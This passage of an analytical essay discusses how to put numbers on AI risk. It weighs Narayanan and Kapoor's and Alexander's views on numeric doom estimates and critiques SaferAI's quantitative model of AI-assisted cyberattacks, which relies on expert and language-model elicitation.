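Narayanan and Kapoor think a poorly grounded number can be worse than a vague word, because people tend to assume that a number comes from a sound method. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. They would reserve "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But the example also supports Alexander's view that the number is better, since nobody would have known what Khan meant by optimism without it.

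The other disagreement is about who a mistake would harm. Alexander mostly discusses people telling one another what they think, where anyone who distrusts an estimate can ignore it, but people can't ignore a law based on one. If a government acts on an estimate that is too high, people lose products, income and freedom for nothing, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They leave possible underestimates out of their discussion for the same reason. But if the estimate is too low, a government that waits for a reliable number also exposes people to a risk of catastrophe that they never agreed to.

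Some decisions don't require a precise estimate. Suppose a rule would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If it costs $50 million, it is worth having whenever the chance is above 0.05 per cent. If it costs $1 billion, the chance must be above 1 per cent. If estimates range from 0.1 to 40 per cent, the cheaper rule is worth having under all of them, but whether the expensive one is worth having depends on which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like the cheaper one, which are worthwhile across a wide range of risks. Someone who trusts an average of 5 per cent would adopt both.

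### A recent model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Cyberattacks happen often, so they suit this kind of estimate better than extinction does. In a report for the research organization SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type,

expected annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker each year × probability of success × damage per success.

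If 100 groups each make 50 attacks a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the total damage is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50 per cent, the total would be about five times as high.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, giving a best guess and a range each time. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. For the other eight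 scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts.

The model defines its outcome well, as annual damage in dollars from one type of attack. It uses a level of AI ability in place of a date. Its "state of the art" dates from October 2025, but readers can enter newer test scores. The model has no values for AI systems that can do more than the hardest tasks it includes.

Its sources are clear but of mixed quality. The figures for attackers without AI draw on incident data, but attackers rarely publicize their failures, so success rates are poorly known. All the figures for AI's effect are judgements. In the one scenario where Murray and colleagues could compare them, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the resulting increases in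 total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The other eight scenarios rely on the language model, which gave much lower results than the experts in this comparison.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is more encouraging about panels of simulated experts. It reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the panels' estimates and known results on three cybersecurity tests. But estimates that are all ten times too low can still correlate perfectly with the truth, and none of these tests measures real-world damage.

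The report treats distributions carefully, but readers have to check which average they are looking at. It compares mean damage with and without AI, while SaferAI's summary plots medians. The human experts' distribution is so lopsided that more than three-quarters of the results are below the mean. In two scenarios, AI appears to reduce the risk. The language model gave some reasons for this, including that current tools could mislead skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which removed some very high values and lowered the mean. Part of AI's apparent benefit therefore comes from the shape of the distributions.

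Murray and colleagues handled correlation better than Alex Bates did in his survey of AI risk, because each run of their simulation uses one expert's answers throughout. But within a run, the four main factors are independent. A commenter on SaferAI's summary objected that profitable attacks attract more attackers, and that heavy losses make companies improve their defences. Jakub Kryś, who co-wrote the report, agreed, but feared that experts might estimate these links so poorly that adding them would not help.

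The way they made the steps conditional also has a weakness. They asked experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded, reasoning that an attack needs every step. This is enough if an attacker can reach each step only by completing all the earlier ones. But they also say that the steps need not follow the order of the attack, in which case success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the others. The experts' values for the later steps may therefore be too low.

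The report explicitly assumes that attackers can get around AI companies' safeguards and that defences don't improve, and it excludes entirely new kinds of attack. Its nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime. It also finds that all four factors contribute about equally to the spread, so investigating any one of them would be less useful than investigating L in the Drake equation.

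The same commenter doubted that multiplying was worthwhile, since experts asked directly for the total damage could allow for profits, defences and anything else the formula omits. Kryś replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may imagine different scenarios when asked a broad one. He acknowledged that SaferAI had not tested which method is more accurate, and hoped to use each to check the other. Direct answers also give a reader less to examine. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. A reader who finds those estimates too high can't tell from the totals which step to dispute.

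Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet compared the model with real incidents. SaferAI hopes to follow the example of nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the major disasters regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with such failures. A model with unreliable totals can still help identify the main sources of risk, provided its steps resemble the real ones.

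Other researchers are extending these methods to risks with less data. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts about programs that use AI to spread between computers. Their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if that ability became widely available. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's approach to biological weapons, where experts have no comparable database of past attacks and must reason about events that have never happened. Kryś wrote in the comments that SaferAI was pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control, the subject of Carlsmith's estimate.
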